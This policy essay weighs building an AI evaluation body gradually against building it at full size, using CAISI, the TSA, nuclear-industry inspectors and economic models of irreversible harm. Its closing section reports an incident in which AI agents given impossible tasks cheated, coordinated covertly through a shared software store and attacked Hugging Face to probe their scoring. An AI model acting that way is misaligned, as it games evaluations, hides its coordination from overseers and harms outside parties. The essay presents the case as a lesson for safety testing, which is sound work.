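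A company can therefore revise its policy often, as Karnofsky wanted, and end up with weaker commitments. Companies get feedback about sales and rivals every day but hardly ever about rare disasters, so a company left to itself will probably learn more from its sales and rivals. An outside body could keep a public record of each change, including whether it made the policy stricter or looser and what evidence the company gave. Lawmakers could also write the few most important commitments into law, because laws are harder to revise.

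### Dror's objection and the pace of AI

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied to Lindblom in 1964 in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* He argued that small changes are enough only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and the problems and the means of dealing with them change little. According to lecture notes from Harding University, *Incrementalism and Implementation*, he also worried that small steps may fail to meet large and growing needs and that praising them gives officials an excuse for inertia.

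AI fits Dror's conditions poorly. The problems change, as when about 700 agents joined an attack that began inside an evaluation. An institute that spent two years carefully improving its tests of single chatbots would have learned little about such an attack. The means of evaluating AI also change, because the best models soon pass nearly every question in a test.

Lindblom answered part of this in a 1979 article, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, which argued that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large one. The argument applies to AI testing only for work that testers can do quickly. If the length of software task that models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, it will grow by the following amounts while a testing body takes a single step. The step durations are illustrative.

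| The body's step | Time it takes | Growth in the length of task models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a test | 2 weeks | 8% |
| Run a trial and revise the method | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| Get security clearance for a recruit | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Win a larger budget | 1 year | 8 times |
| Build a secure computing centre | 2 years | 64 times |

A model that can complete longer tasks isn't proportionally more dangerous, so these figures measure how outdated a step may be, not how much risk has grown. Even so, a team that corrects its tests every fortnight faces almost the stable conditions that Dror required. If a team has to wait a year for funding, conditions are no longer stable, and its experience with earlier models may be a poor guide.

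*Choice in a changing world* suggests that officials proceed by small steps when they think conditions are stable, and may become more "entrepreneurial" when they see rapid change. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, officials who work on the same tests every week may keep taking small steps because they haven't noticed that conditions are no longer stable.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a way round this called "mixed scanning", which the notes from Harding University compare to using two cameras, one for the whole scene and one for close-ups of a small part of it. The health ministry's unit could spend most of the year on hospital records but set aside a week every quarter to look for things the newest models can do that it has no test for. That would take its six people 24 person-weeks a year, less than a tenth of their time.

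Small steps therefore work much better for test questions, scoring rules and working relationships, which a body can change within weeks, than for clearances, budgets and buildings. If the unit discovers at its quarterly review that it needs a secure computing centre, it should have started work on one about two years earlier.

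## Building at full size before the need is proven

The upfront strategy is to put most of the staff, facilities and powers in place before anyone has proved the need for them, to avoid a delay like the health ministry unit's. Its supporters accept that this may waste some money. Few of them want to build everything early, so the argument is mostly about which parts can't wait and how much waste to tolerate.

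### Lead times

Whether a body can safely wait to build depends on how much warning it will get. If a secure computing centre takes 24 months to build, and the first clear sign that it is needed comes eight months before the dangerous models do, a body that waits for the sign will have no centre for the first 16 months that those models exist.

The Federation of American Scientists built its plan for an enlarged CAISI, called "CAISI+", around this problem. It accepts that the country may not need the full centre immediately, but wants work on secure computing to start at once. The most sensitive part would have no connection to outside networks and would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. The plan cites the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough, so building anything would first require new security research.

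In the first six months, CAISI+ would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department and begin the security research and purchasing. Construction would start and most recruiting would happen between months 12 and 18. Full capacity would follow, with a target of early 2027. This schedule looks optimistic for a kind of building nobody has built before. It is also now out of reach, because the plan dates from mid-2025 and CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 was still only $10 million.

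Even this plan has stages. Congress would authorise the centre for five years, and congressional auditors would review the work after three. The director could put warnings about AI in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of national security officials. But the White House would first study whether the centre also needed powers over companies, such as the power to demand documents.

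### Fixed costs and missing parts

Some costs are the same for a small body as for a large one. Suppose a secure site, with its guards and administrators, costs $10 million a year however many people use it. In the earlier worked example, 96 people at $400,000 each run 32 evaluations a year, so each evaluation would cost about $1.5 million with the site included. A body of 12 people could run four, at $3.7 million each. A politician comparing those figures might close the small body as poor value, even though its evaluations cost more mainly because the cost of the site is spread over fewer of them.

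A small body can avoid much of this by sharing a site, as CAISI+ would at first. But the site's owner will usually put its own work first, so a shared site is least reliable in an emergency, when everyone wants to use it.

Other parts are worth little on their own. Watney compares AI policy to the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because a failure in one area can undo progress in others. For instance, developers might agree to coordinate on safety, then abandon the agreement because their lawyers fear it would break competition law.

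A testing body has similar weak points. A biologist with security clearance can't test a copy of Heron's weights without somewhere secure to keep it, and the secure site is no use if Northgate won't hand over the weights. So half the money may buy much less than half the testing. Partial funding can also produce misleading evidence. If the ministry hires the biologist first as a trial, and she has nothing secret to test for a year, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the post was unnecessary.

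### Political openings

Governments often leave a subject alone for years and then make many changes at once. One of Watney's examples is the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite, after which the United States created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a new education programme within a year. He expects one or more such moments for AI, perhaps after a major cyberattack or a child safety crisis. A founder who asks for a little money at a time may find that the moment has passed before the second request.

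Watney therefore wants people to prepare detailed proposals in advance, including the legislative language. A costed plan would have addressed Obernolte's stated reason for withdrawing his $100 million amendment for CAISI, though it wouldn't have lifted the House's spending ceiling.

Watney's support for the upfront strategy is qualified, however. He took his essay's title from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 rejected master plans for controlling dangerous technology in favour of "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Watney thinks AI will need the same approach, partly because experts keep changing their minds. Two or three years ago, the consensus in AI safety was that models should learn from alignment research so that they would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that this material should be left out of training, because it can also teach models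 how to evade safeguards. A law based on the earlier advice would now require what many researchers consider a mistake.

Watney disagrees with the small-steps strategy because he doubts that AI will allow even a decade of trial and error. The nuclear era had about 25 years to build its institutions. He wants to fit the same learning into a few years, so he would build capable institutions early and let them make small decisions afterwards. One of his ideas is to charter two or three organisations with the same mission but different approaches. Three organisations working at once could learn about as much in a year as one learns in three. But each would need its own managers and secure space, and all would compete for the same few specialists.

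### How much waste to accept

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for more spending than Watney does. It starts from the possibility that, within ten years, AI could begin to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but governments will have to oversee them, and recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing suitable laws takes years. The paper concludes that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend an "almost unlimited" amount on being able to regulate well later.

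In practice, this means collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers and hiring more experts than current rules require. It could also mean creating a reserve corps of specialists from private companies who would advise the government in an emergency.

They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure. On that reasoning, a $100 million programme is worthwhile if success would be worth more than $2 billion, which isn't much for a technology of this importance. Nearly any programme would pass this test, so it doesn't help a minister choose between a secure building and 50 more testers. Experts are also scarce, and 50 whom a government hires in case it needs them can't also work at METR. The reserve corps is better because its members keep their ordinary jobs until somebody calls them.

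Critics might also worry that a government with a large regulator will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock want elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them. So they would hire staff and gather information early but wait to add most new powers over companies.

It seems right to build expertise before writing detailed rules, because the rules go out of date faster. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its advanced R1 system. An expert can learn about a cheaper training method in an afternoon, but changing the bill's threshold would have required another act of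 the legislature.

Even inexpensive preparation can be fragile. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models send regular safety reports to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

### What a partial step can teach

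Economists had a similar argument in the 1990s, when formerly communist countries were deciding whether to introduce markets all at once or in stages. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models that choice mathematically, assuming that nobody knows in advance whether the reforms will work, either for the whole economy or for particular people.

A government that goes in stages sees some results before it commits to the rest, and it can turn back while turning back is still fairly cheap. A government that does everything at once gives up that chance, but it doesn't have to live with a half-finished system. The basic trade-off, in a much simpler form than theirs, is that stages are better when:

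(1 − *p*) × *q* × *S* > *p* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the full project is needed, and *q* is the chance that, if it isn't needed, the first stage will show that. *S* is the money saved by stopping early, and *D* is the cost of making do with an incomplete project in the meantime if the full one is needed.

Suppose a testing body is considering a secure centre and thinks there is a 60% chance it will need one. Stopping after a first stage would save $140 million, but if the centre were needed, building in stages would delay it by a year and cost $50 million. The table shows how the case for building in stages depends on how much the first stage reveals about the need and how much the delay costs.

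| Chance that the first stage reveals a mistake | Cost of delay | Expected saving from stages | Expected cost of stages | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | $56 million | $30 million | Stages |
| 50% | $50 million | $28 million | $30 million | Full project, narrowly |
| 100% | $100 million | $56 million | $60 million | Full project, narrowly |

The cost of delay is the hardest of these to estimate, especially when the harm can't be undone.

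The first stage has to help show whether the full project is needed. Before building a secure centre, for example, a country could run secret tests on borrowed computers for six months and see how often the testers run out of time or space. That would be a better first stage than building the centre's first floor, which would provide no evidence that the country needs one.

Dewatripont and Roland also found that reform in stages may be easier to start, and that a good sequence creates supporters for the later stages. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, explains that this can happen when the government begins with a popular reform that can't last without the others. Voters who like the first results then have to support the rest to keep them.

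This may not work for a testing body, because the popular parts don't depend on the expensive ones. Hospitals that value the allergy test can keep it without supporting a secure centre for testing weapons risks. A founder who starts with useful everyday tests will gain supporters but still have to make a separate case for the centre.

Roland noticed a contradiction in the argument for doing everything at once. Its supporters say both that partial reforms don't work and that governments get stuck with them. But if a partial reform doesn't work, a government will soon have to finish it or give it up. CAISI ran for years on a small budget and completed more than 40 evaluations. A small testing body can evidently be both useful and stable, so fewer of its parts depend on one another than supporters of building at full size assume. The secure centre and its cleared staff are probably the main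 exception.

The history of those economies doesn't settle which approach is better. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says that countries which reformed early and quickly ended up far ahead of gradual reformers on income and human development. Roland points to China, which reformed gradually and grew for 20 years, and to the unexpected fall in output elsewhere after governments freed prices. Countries that could reform quickly may also have had better institutions to begin with. And rebuilding an economy is very different from setting up an office of 100 people.

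### The Transportation Security Administration

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is a closer example because Congress built it quickly, at full size and during a political opening. Congress created it on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the 11 September terrorist attacks. The TSA began with 12 employees. It had one year to replace private passenger screeners with federal employees, and until the end of 2002 to have all checked bags screened for explosives.

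The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then asked companies to bid for the recruitment work before it knew how many screeners it wanted, and told them to assume between 28,000 and 50,000. In February 2002 it gave the contract to NCS Pearson, which proposed to hire 30,000 people through its existing offices for $104 million. TSA later became part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose Office of Inspector General described these events in its *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005).

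Within a month TSA changed the plan. It wanted applicants to live within two hours' drive of a recruitment centre, so it told NCS Pearson to set up about 150 temporary ones, apparently without working out what they would cost. TSA didn't supply a schedule of airports until June. By the end of the contract, NCS Pearson had assessed more than nine times as many people as it had first expected, in less than half the time.

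By the end of 2002, TSA had hired 56,267 screeners and the contract had grown to $741 million, or about $13,200 per person hired, compared with about $3,500 in the original proposal. The inspector general couldn't say how much money better planning would have saved, because more applicants failed the assessment than expected, which would have raised the cost anyway. But the legal deadlines generally drove the agency's decisions, rather than analysis of costs or needs.

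The rush did achieve what Congress had asked for. *Transportation Security Administration* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, notes that TSA reported meeting both deadlines, at more than 400 airports, and praises its start on planning and performance management. The report's count of just over 44,000 screeners may include only those already trained and at work.

It is harder to tell how well the screeners did their job. TSA and its overseers covertly test screening for weaknesses. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020), between May 2015 and June 2019 TSA identified 62 possible risks from covert tests and reports of new threats, and changed its training in response to 56 of them. Peter Neffenger, who ran TSA for part of that time, told a congressional hearing that it had retrained all its front-line staff, including in how their machines work (Courthouse News). Kelly, from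 the inspector general's office, later testified that TSA still lacked a consistent, robust training programme.

These numbers don't measure how often screeners missed a weapon, and any security agency has to update its training as threats change. But it is worrying that TSA had to teach its staff how their machines work more than a decade after the hiring rush. TSA had met its hiring deadline, which was easy to check, but nobody had set a similar deadline for showing that the screeners could find what they were looking for.

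An AI testing body could make the same mistake more easily, because AI testers are still working out what to measure, whereas airport screeners knew they were looking for weapons and explosives. If Congress ordered CAISI to employ 100 testers within a year, the agency could probably hire them, but they might spend their time running tests that don't work. The extra staff would then make the results look more authoritative without making them more accurate.

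TSA isn't a fair test of every plan to build at full size upfront, though. It had to hire tens of thousands of people with almost no managers, whereas CAISI+ would start from a working institute and add perhaps a hundred. Congress had also ruled out keeping the old system. The main lesson for a founder is that the people who design and check the tests should be hired first, even in a hurry, because everyone hired later will depend on their work.

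### What a body could reuse if the forecast is wrong

Errors are expensive to correct in large projects that take years and need most of their money at the start. A team that writes a bad test finds out within weeks and rewrites it, but a team that designs the wrong building may not find out until it opens, after the money has been spent and when the people who chose the design have every reason to defend it. Roland similarly warns that rapid, irreversible economic reforms can trap a country in a bad outcome.

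Some reformers wanted to build something their opponents couldn't undo. After what happened to CAISI in 2026, the founder of a testing body may want the same. But a building offers little protection against a hostile minister, who can stop the staff from publishing without closing it. It also commits the body to one idea of what testing involves. A centre designed in 2025 to hold one model's weights on a few hundred chips might be too small to study hundreds of agents working together, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

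The danger of building at full size too early depends on what the body buys. The table groups its main assets by what would happen to them if AI progress stalled or if the serious threats turned out to be different from those expected.

| Asset | Other uses | Loss if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and statisticians | Testing AI in hospitals, banks and public offices | Small |
| Reserve of outside experts | They stay in their ordinary jobs | Small |
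| General test software | Other models and tasks | Small |
| Advanced chips | Other public research | Moderate, because chips age quickly |
| Cleared specialists in one kind of weapon | Work for other security agencies | Moderate |
| Tests for one threat | Few | Nearly all of their cost, but they would have expired soon anyway |
| Secure centre | Other secret work, if an agency wants it in that place | Large |
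| Detailed rules written into law | None | Hard to price, because bad rules can last for years |

Staff costs make up about two-thirds of the testing body's yearly budget in the worked example, and staff can be reassigned. A government that hires 50 good engineers too early will have paid for some work it didn't urgently need, but it can give them other systems to test. The case for hiring early is therefore fairly strong, as long as the body has useful work for the engineers and isn't taking them from somewhere that needs them more.

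The secure centre is the difficult case because it takes the longest to build and is among the hardest assets to reuse. But much of the lead time comes before construction. In the CAISI+ plan, security research and purchasing start in the first six months, and building starts after a year. If the design and research cost $15 million of a $200 million project, a government could pay for them now and decide about the rest in a year. It would then have lost little or no time if it chose to build. If it didn't, it would have lost $15 million, though it could still use some of the research to protect other computers.

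## Which strategy suits severe or irreversible failures

A government that pays $15 million to design a secure centre, and leaves the rest for later, gains a year to learn. How much it learns depends on the kind of failure it is worried about. The health ministry's unit found Heron's missed allergies quickly because there were many of them. If the worry is a disaster that might happen once in a generation, the government learns very little from a year without one, and if the disaster does happen, it may be too late to use the lesson.

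### When failure can teach

Learning from failure works when errors are visible, frequent and survivable. The missed allergies met all three conditions because staff could see them in the records, they happened often, and doctors could still check the originals.

Trial and error is harder to use against many technological dangers. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) agree with Lindblom that people need it to solve complex problems. But evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took even longer. Polluted groundwater can take centuries to recover, so the damage can last long after people notice the error. Some trials affect the whole planet at once. And American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals, far too many for regulators to watch each one closely.

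AI errors can be hard to see too. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had, and a scheming model would hide its errors. Some errors are also permanent, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are on the internet.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in machine learning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. A learner that has tried neither can't tell which is which. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on the assumption that the learner can recover from any mistake.

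Without that assumption, a good average isn't enough. A learner with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 decisions without one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner consult a mentor who already knows how to behave. They prove that, in general, a learner either has to ask constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The learner can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

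These are theorems about algorithms, so they are weak evidence of how real institutions perform. But they suggest what a founder should look for. Biologists and air-crash investigators can act as mentors for parts of the work, but nobody has overseen AI systems much more capable than today's. The assumption about similar situations is also least reliable when a new model can do something that earlier ones couldn't.

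### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at a fixed rate *f*, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can claim only that the complication rate is probably below 3%. The approximation works for more than about 30 trials.

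To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluation body therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. It could afford 3,000 test runs, at $1.5 million in total for the earlier price of $500 each, but they would show only how the model behaves in the test. If the trials are real releases, at 32 a year, they would take 94 years. Even that is optimistic, because releases aren't independent. One flawed training method could affect several developers' models in the same year, and the last model would have little in common with the first.

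We learn even less from three years without a disaster. Putting *n* = 3 into the exact equation shows that such a record is compatible with a yearly chance of disaster as high as 63%. Almost everyone thinks the chance is lower, but they need evidence other than the record to support that.

A clean record also depends on how hard people looked for failures. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells researchers who find no harmful events to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients they followed, and for how long. An evaluator should ask Northgate the same about Heron, because a million conversations without a reported incident are little evidence of safety if nobody read the logs.

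Understanding how a system fails can partly make up for a short track record. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have tended to manage risks better when they knew what caused them, even if the technology was new. Engineers can use what they know about steel to calculate when a new bridge will collapse. AI researchers can't yet predict a model's failures this way, so a body that audits AI has neither a long track record nor a good theory to rely on.

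### Sunk money and lasting harm

When evidence arrives slowly, a founder has to decide what to do before it comes. Economists have studied a similar choice in environmental policy, where both the damage and the cost of preventing it can be permanent.

Suppose a dam in a wild valley would earn $10 million. Left alone, the valley is worth either nothing or $18 million, with equal odds, and botanists will know which in a year. Its average value is $9 million, so a government that had to make a final choice today would build the dam. If the government waits, it can build the dam if the valley proves worthless and preserve the valley if not, for an average gain of $14 million. The chance to learn is worth the extra $4 million, minus the cost of a year's delay.

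Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this possibility of learning adds to the value of preserving the valley, and that a good policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat. Claude Henry made the same point that year. Publishing Heron's weights is like building the dam. Northgate can wait and publish them next year if they prove safe, but it can't take them back once they're published.

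Spending can be irreversible too. A power company that fits an expensive filter can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) weighs such sunk costs, which favour waiting, against lasting harm, which favours acting early. In one of his numerical examples, a regulator has to decide when to spend $4 billion on stopping a pollutant. The regulator should act once 6.7 million tons have built up if the pollutant never decays, but should wait until there are 13 million tons if it decays by about 2% a year, because the damage is then less permanent.

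Making the future much less predictable in the same example raises the first of those thresholds from 6.7 to 16.2 million tons. Greater uncertainty favors waiting here, even though the damage is permanent, because waiting one more month adds only a month's pollution, whereas acting commits the regulator to the whole cost. The regulator can use that time to see whether the problem becomes less serious.

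This reasoning applies less well to an AI evaluation body. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, nearly all the harm could come from one event during the month of waiting. The body's costs are also only partly sunk, and Pindyck says it may be extreme to assume that all of a policy's costs are sunk. Both differences favour building earlier than his model implies, except for assets that are hard to reuse, like the secure centre.

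He also describes the economist Charles Kolstad's result that, if preventing pollution involves no sunk cost, faster learning is a reason to pollute less now. With sunk costs, faster learning could be a reason to pollute either less or more now. Briefly holding a model's release is close to the case without sunk costs, because the developer can still release the model later. If better tests will be ready in two months, a developer has more reason to wait for them, as long as the delay isn't too expensive.

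### Working out when to build early

Suppose a government can build a full evaluation body now for $100 million, or a small one for $20 million. These amounts match Obernolte's estimate for CAISI and the sum in his bill, but are treated here as one-off costs. The government thinks there is a 20% chance that frontier AI is highly dangerous. The small body will find out whether it is by the end of the first period, and if so, the government will pay $100 million to expand that body.

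If the danger is high, there is a 10% chance of disaster in the first period. A full body would halve that chance, and the small one wouldn't affect it. If the danger is low, there is no disaster.

Starting small costs $20 million plus a 20% chance of paying another $100 million, or $40 million on average. Building at full size costs $60 million more. In return, it reduces the chance of disaster by 20% × 10% × 50%, or one percentage point. That is worth $60 million if the disaster would cost more than $6 billion. In general, building upfront is better when the loss *L* satisfies:

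*L* > (*K* − *s* − *pK*) ÷ (*pqr*)

Here *K* is the cost of the full body, *s* the cost of the small one, *p* the chance that the danger is high, *q* the chance of disaster in the first period if the danger is high, and *r* the fraction of *q* that the full body removes. The calculation omits the second period because, by then, both strategies have produced a full body wherever one is needed.

| Assumptions | Extra expected cost of building upfront | Fall in the chance of disaster | Loss that justifies building upfront |
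|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $60 million | 1 percentage point | $6 billion |
| Immature methods: the full body removes only 10% of the risk | $60 million | 0.2 points | $30 billion |
| The small body misses 20% of high dangers, and the second period is risky too | $64 million | 1.6 points | $4 billion |

The $6 billion in the basic case is six times the minimum damage that Illinois law counts as a catastrophe. On these numbers, a founder worried about disasters near that minimum should start small, and one worried about a serious pandemic should build at once.

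Immature testing methods raise the threshold to $30 billion because an auditing body costs just as much when it can't stop most disasters. Better tests would make the same staff and buildings far more useful, which is another reason to hire the test designers first.

In the last row, the small body recognises high danger only 80% of the time, rather than always. This leaves a 4% chance that the danger is high and the government enters the second period without knowing it. Suppose the chance of disaster is then 30%, which a full body would again halve. Building upfront prevents 0.6 percentage points of risk on top of the one point from the first period. Starting small also becomes slightly cheaper, because the government expands less often, but the saving makes little difference. The threshold falls to $4 billion.

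A small body with poor tests is probably also bad at noticing danger, and so less likely to know when to grow. If it recognises high danger only 20% of the time and a full body removes only 10% of the risk in either period, the threshold is about $11 billion. Poor methods are therefore a weaker argument for starting small than the $30 billion figure suggests.

The example assumes that small bodies prevent nothing, which may be unfair to them. If the small body removed a quarter of the first-period risk in the basic case, the full body's advantage would halve and the threshold would double to $12 billion. When AISI started, it was much smaller than it is now, but developers still fixed problems it had found.

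### Limits of expected value

The thresholds are less precise than they look because they depend on several guesses multiplied together. In the basic case, doubling *p*, *q* and *r* would give a threshold of $500 million, and halving all three would give $56 billion. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of an AI disaster to within a factor of two, so the calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a strategy.

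Averages can also hide a tipping point. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that pollution may do little damage up to an unknown level and catastrophic damage beyond it. Suppose an accident is equally likely to release 10 agents or 90, and a hospital network can cope with up to 60. The average of 50 looks safe, but half the accidents would overwhelm the network. Pindyck agrees that unknown tipping points are a reason for caution, then asks how much caution is justified, and whether countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions to 1930 levels.

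The cost today of a lasting loss depends heavily on how much weight people give to the future. Economists usually count a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar today, but they disagree about how much less. If a disaster cost $1 billion a year forever, its total cost today would be $50 billion at a discount rate of 2% and $25 billion at 4%. The threshold for building the full body when methods are immature is $30 billion, which lies between these totals, so the choice of rate would decide whether the government should build it.

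Some losses, such as human extinction, have no sensible price. The cost of extinction exceeds any threshold in the table, so the formula would justify nearly any precaution, as Winter and Bullock's reasoning did. A founder can still ask which way of spending $100 million would reduce risk the most, but can't use the size of the disaster to show that a particular body is worth building.

Governments may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to prevent a disaster. People buy fire insurance even though the average customer pays in more than they get back, because they can afford the premium but not the loss of the house. This argument favours the upfront strategy when a country couldn't recover from the disaster, but it doesn't apply to a breach that one company can repair in a week.

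### Caution, reliability and resilience

A third option, besides a small body or a full one, is to make the trials themselves smaller. Morone and Woodhouse noticed that the United States had avoided the catastrophes many people had predicted from nuclear power, toxic chemicals and genetic engineering. They looked for an explanation in how regulators worked and found a "surprisingly intelligent" but often incomplete system.

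Regulators tried to limit the damage from accidents they couldn't prevent, and they set priorities because they couldn't examine everything. They tested for dangers instead of waiting to discover them in use, and they sometimes assumed the worst until they knew more. In the 1970s, for example, American scientists working with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, had to follow strict containment rules. The authorities later relaxed these rules, and by 1988 researchers had done thousands of experiments without a known health problem.

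This strategy is still trial and error, but each error is meant to stay small enough to survive. The small-steps strategy starts with a small overseer, whereas here the overseer may be well staffed from the beginning and the developer has to start with limited experiments and earn permission for larger ones. For AI, that could mean giving a new model to a few hundred customers before publishing its weights. The overseer needs enough staff to check each stage, and someone needs the power to stop the next one.

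Morone and Woodhouse admit that the good record might have been luck, or that some cancers might not have appeared yet. By the rule of three, a few decades without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate of one every 20 years or so. They also counted only events inside the United States, which excludes the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed several thousand people. Governments have since been far less successful at controlling the greenhouse effect, one of their five case studies. Their strategies still look sensible, but the record is weak evidence that they prevented disaster.

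Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied organisations that can't rely on learning from major failures, because even one would do too much harm. Their work in the early 1990s, with colleagues at Berkeley, covered air traffic control, the electricity supply and aircraft carriers. These organisations keep spare people and equipment, rehearse emergencies and encourage staff to report small mistakes. When something goes wrong, authority passes from senior managers to whoever on the spot knows most about the problem; on a carrier deck, for example, even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

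An evaluation body could run its most dangerous tests this way, but it needs the spare staff and the rehearsals before the first one, which favours the upfront strategy for this part of the work. The rest of the comparison is less convincing because AI evaluators often meet a new kind of system every few months, while air traffic controllers guide thousands of flights a day using methods they understand well. Controllers also make many small errors, from which they learn where larger ones might come from.

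The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will sometimes combine in unforeseen ways. Extra safeguards can make this worse by adding complexity. Researchers now mostly treat his theory and the Berkeley group's as complementary, since an organisation can be very careful and still run a system that is hard to make safe. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a software store that OpenAI provided for routine work.

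In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky was sceptical of trying to prevent every danger in advance. He argued that people are bad at predicting which dangers will occur, and that money spent on the wrong ones isn't available for the right one. Refusing to try something until it is proven safe also gives up any safety it would have brought. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it, but accepted that prevention makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know how to stop it.

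A government that followed Wildavsky would spend less on a secure centre for one kind of weapon and more on preparations that help with many kinds of trouble, such as a team of general engineers, hospital backups and practice at restoring computer systems. This advice fits most AI harms so far, because people have been able to repair them.

Resilience, however, depends on surviving the failure. Backups can restore a hospital's records, but they can't bring back patients who died or remove a pathogen from the population. Resilience also has to be built before the disaster, so favoring it doesn't justify delaying all spending. Wildavsky's view therefore seems right for frequent, repairable failures, and it gives a founder good reason to invest in general skills first. It is much less persuasive for harms that spread by themselves or can't be reversed, where even a rough forecast may justify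 preparing early.

### Learning from near misses

An organisation that can't risk a disaster can still learn from near misses, failures that could have become disasters but didn't. Suppose it has ten near misses a year and one disaster for every 50 near misses, or about one disaster every five years. If a new safeguard halved the rate of both, the fall in near misses would be fairly clear within a few years, whereas the fall in disasters could take decades to show.

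Learning from near misses works only if near misses and disasters have similar causes, and if people treat a near miss as a warning. They can easily take it as evidence that the system is safe instead. NASA engineers found damaged O-rings after several shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, and managers kept approving launches partly because the earlier flights had returned safely.

#### The nuclear industry's inspectors

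The American nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve in time to prevent a meltdown. Eighteen months later, operators of a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted. Some engineers had understood the danger after the Ohio incident, but the Three Mile Island operators had received no clear warning.

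The accident gave the industry a severe but survivable warning, because it was a financial disaster for the plant's owner but did little direct harm to the public. Morone and Woodhouse report that the average radiation dose to people within 50 miles was less than 1% of what they receive in a year from natural and other background sources.

Later in 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects each nuclear plant with teams that include experienced staff from other plants, and it shares lessons from incidents with the whole industry. Its detailed reports are confidential, so staff can be franker than they might be with a regulator. Company heads learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes the institute's ratings into account. The companies have a strong reason to care about one another's plants, because an accident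 at any plant could turn the public against the whole industry.

American plants became more reliable over the next two decades, but not only because of the institute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, tightened its rules in that time, and operators gained experience. Peer pressure also had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant closed only when the regulator ordered it to in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither the institute nor the regulator had caught.

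Frontier developers could set up a similar institute, and an accident at one would probably hurt the others too. But most American power companies in 1979 had local monopolies and could share methods without losing customers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly, and a visiting inspector from one would learn very valuable commercial information about the other. An AI institute would need its own inspectors rather than staff borrowed from developers. It would also need a regulator that could act when confidential criticism had no effect.

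#### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack was a real breach, but it could have been much worse, so it has some of the value of a near miss. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside investigation. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, interviewing nine researchers and examining the agents' reasoning.

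They found that the trouble began when OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents impossible hacking tasks in a test. These agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages in the software store. They also worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed that the scoring system would read their records and disqualify them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

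Some of the lessons are easy to apply. Evaluators can remove impossible tasks and give each agent its own software store, and any developer can do this without having been attacked first.

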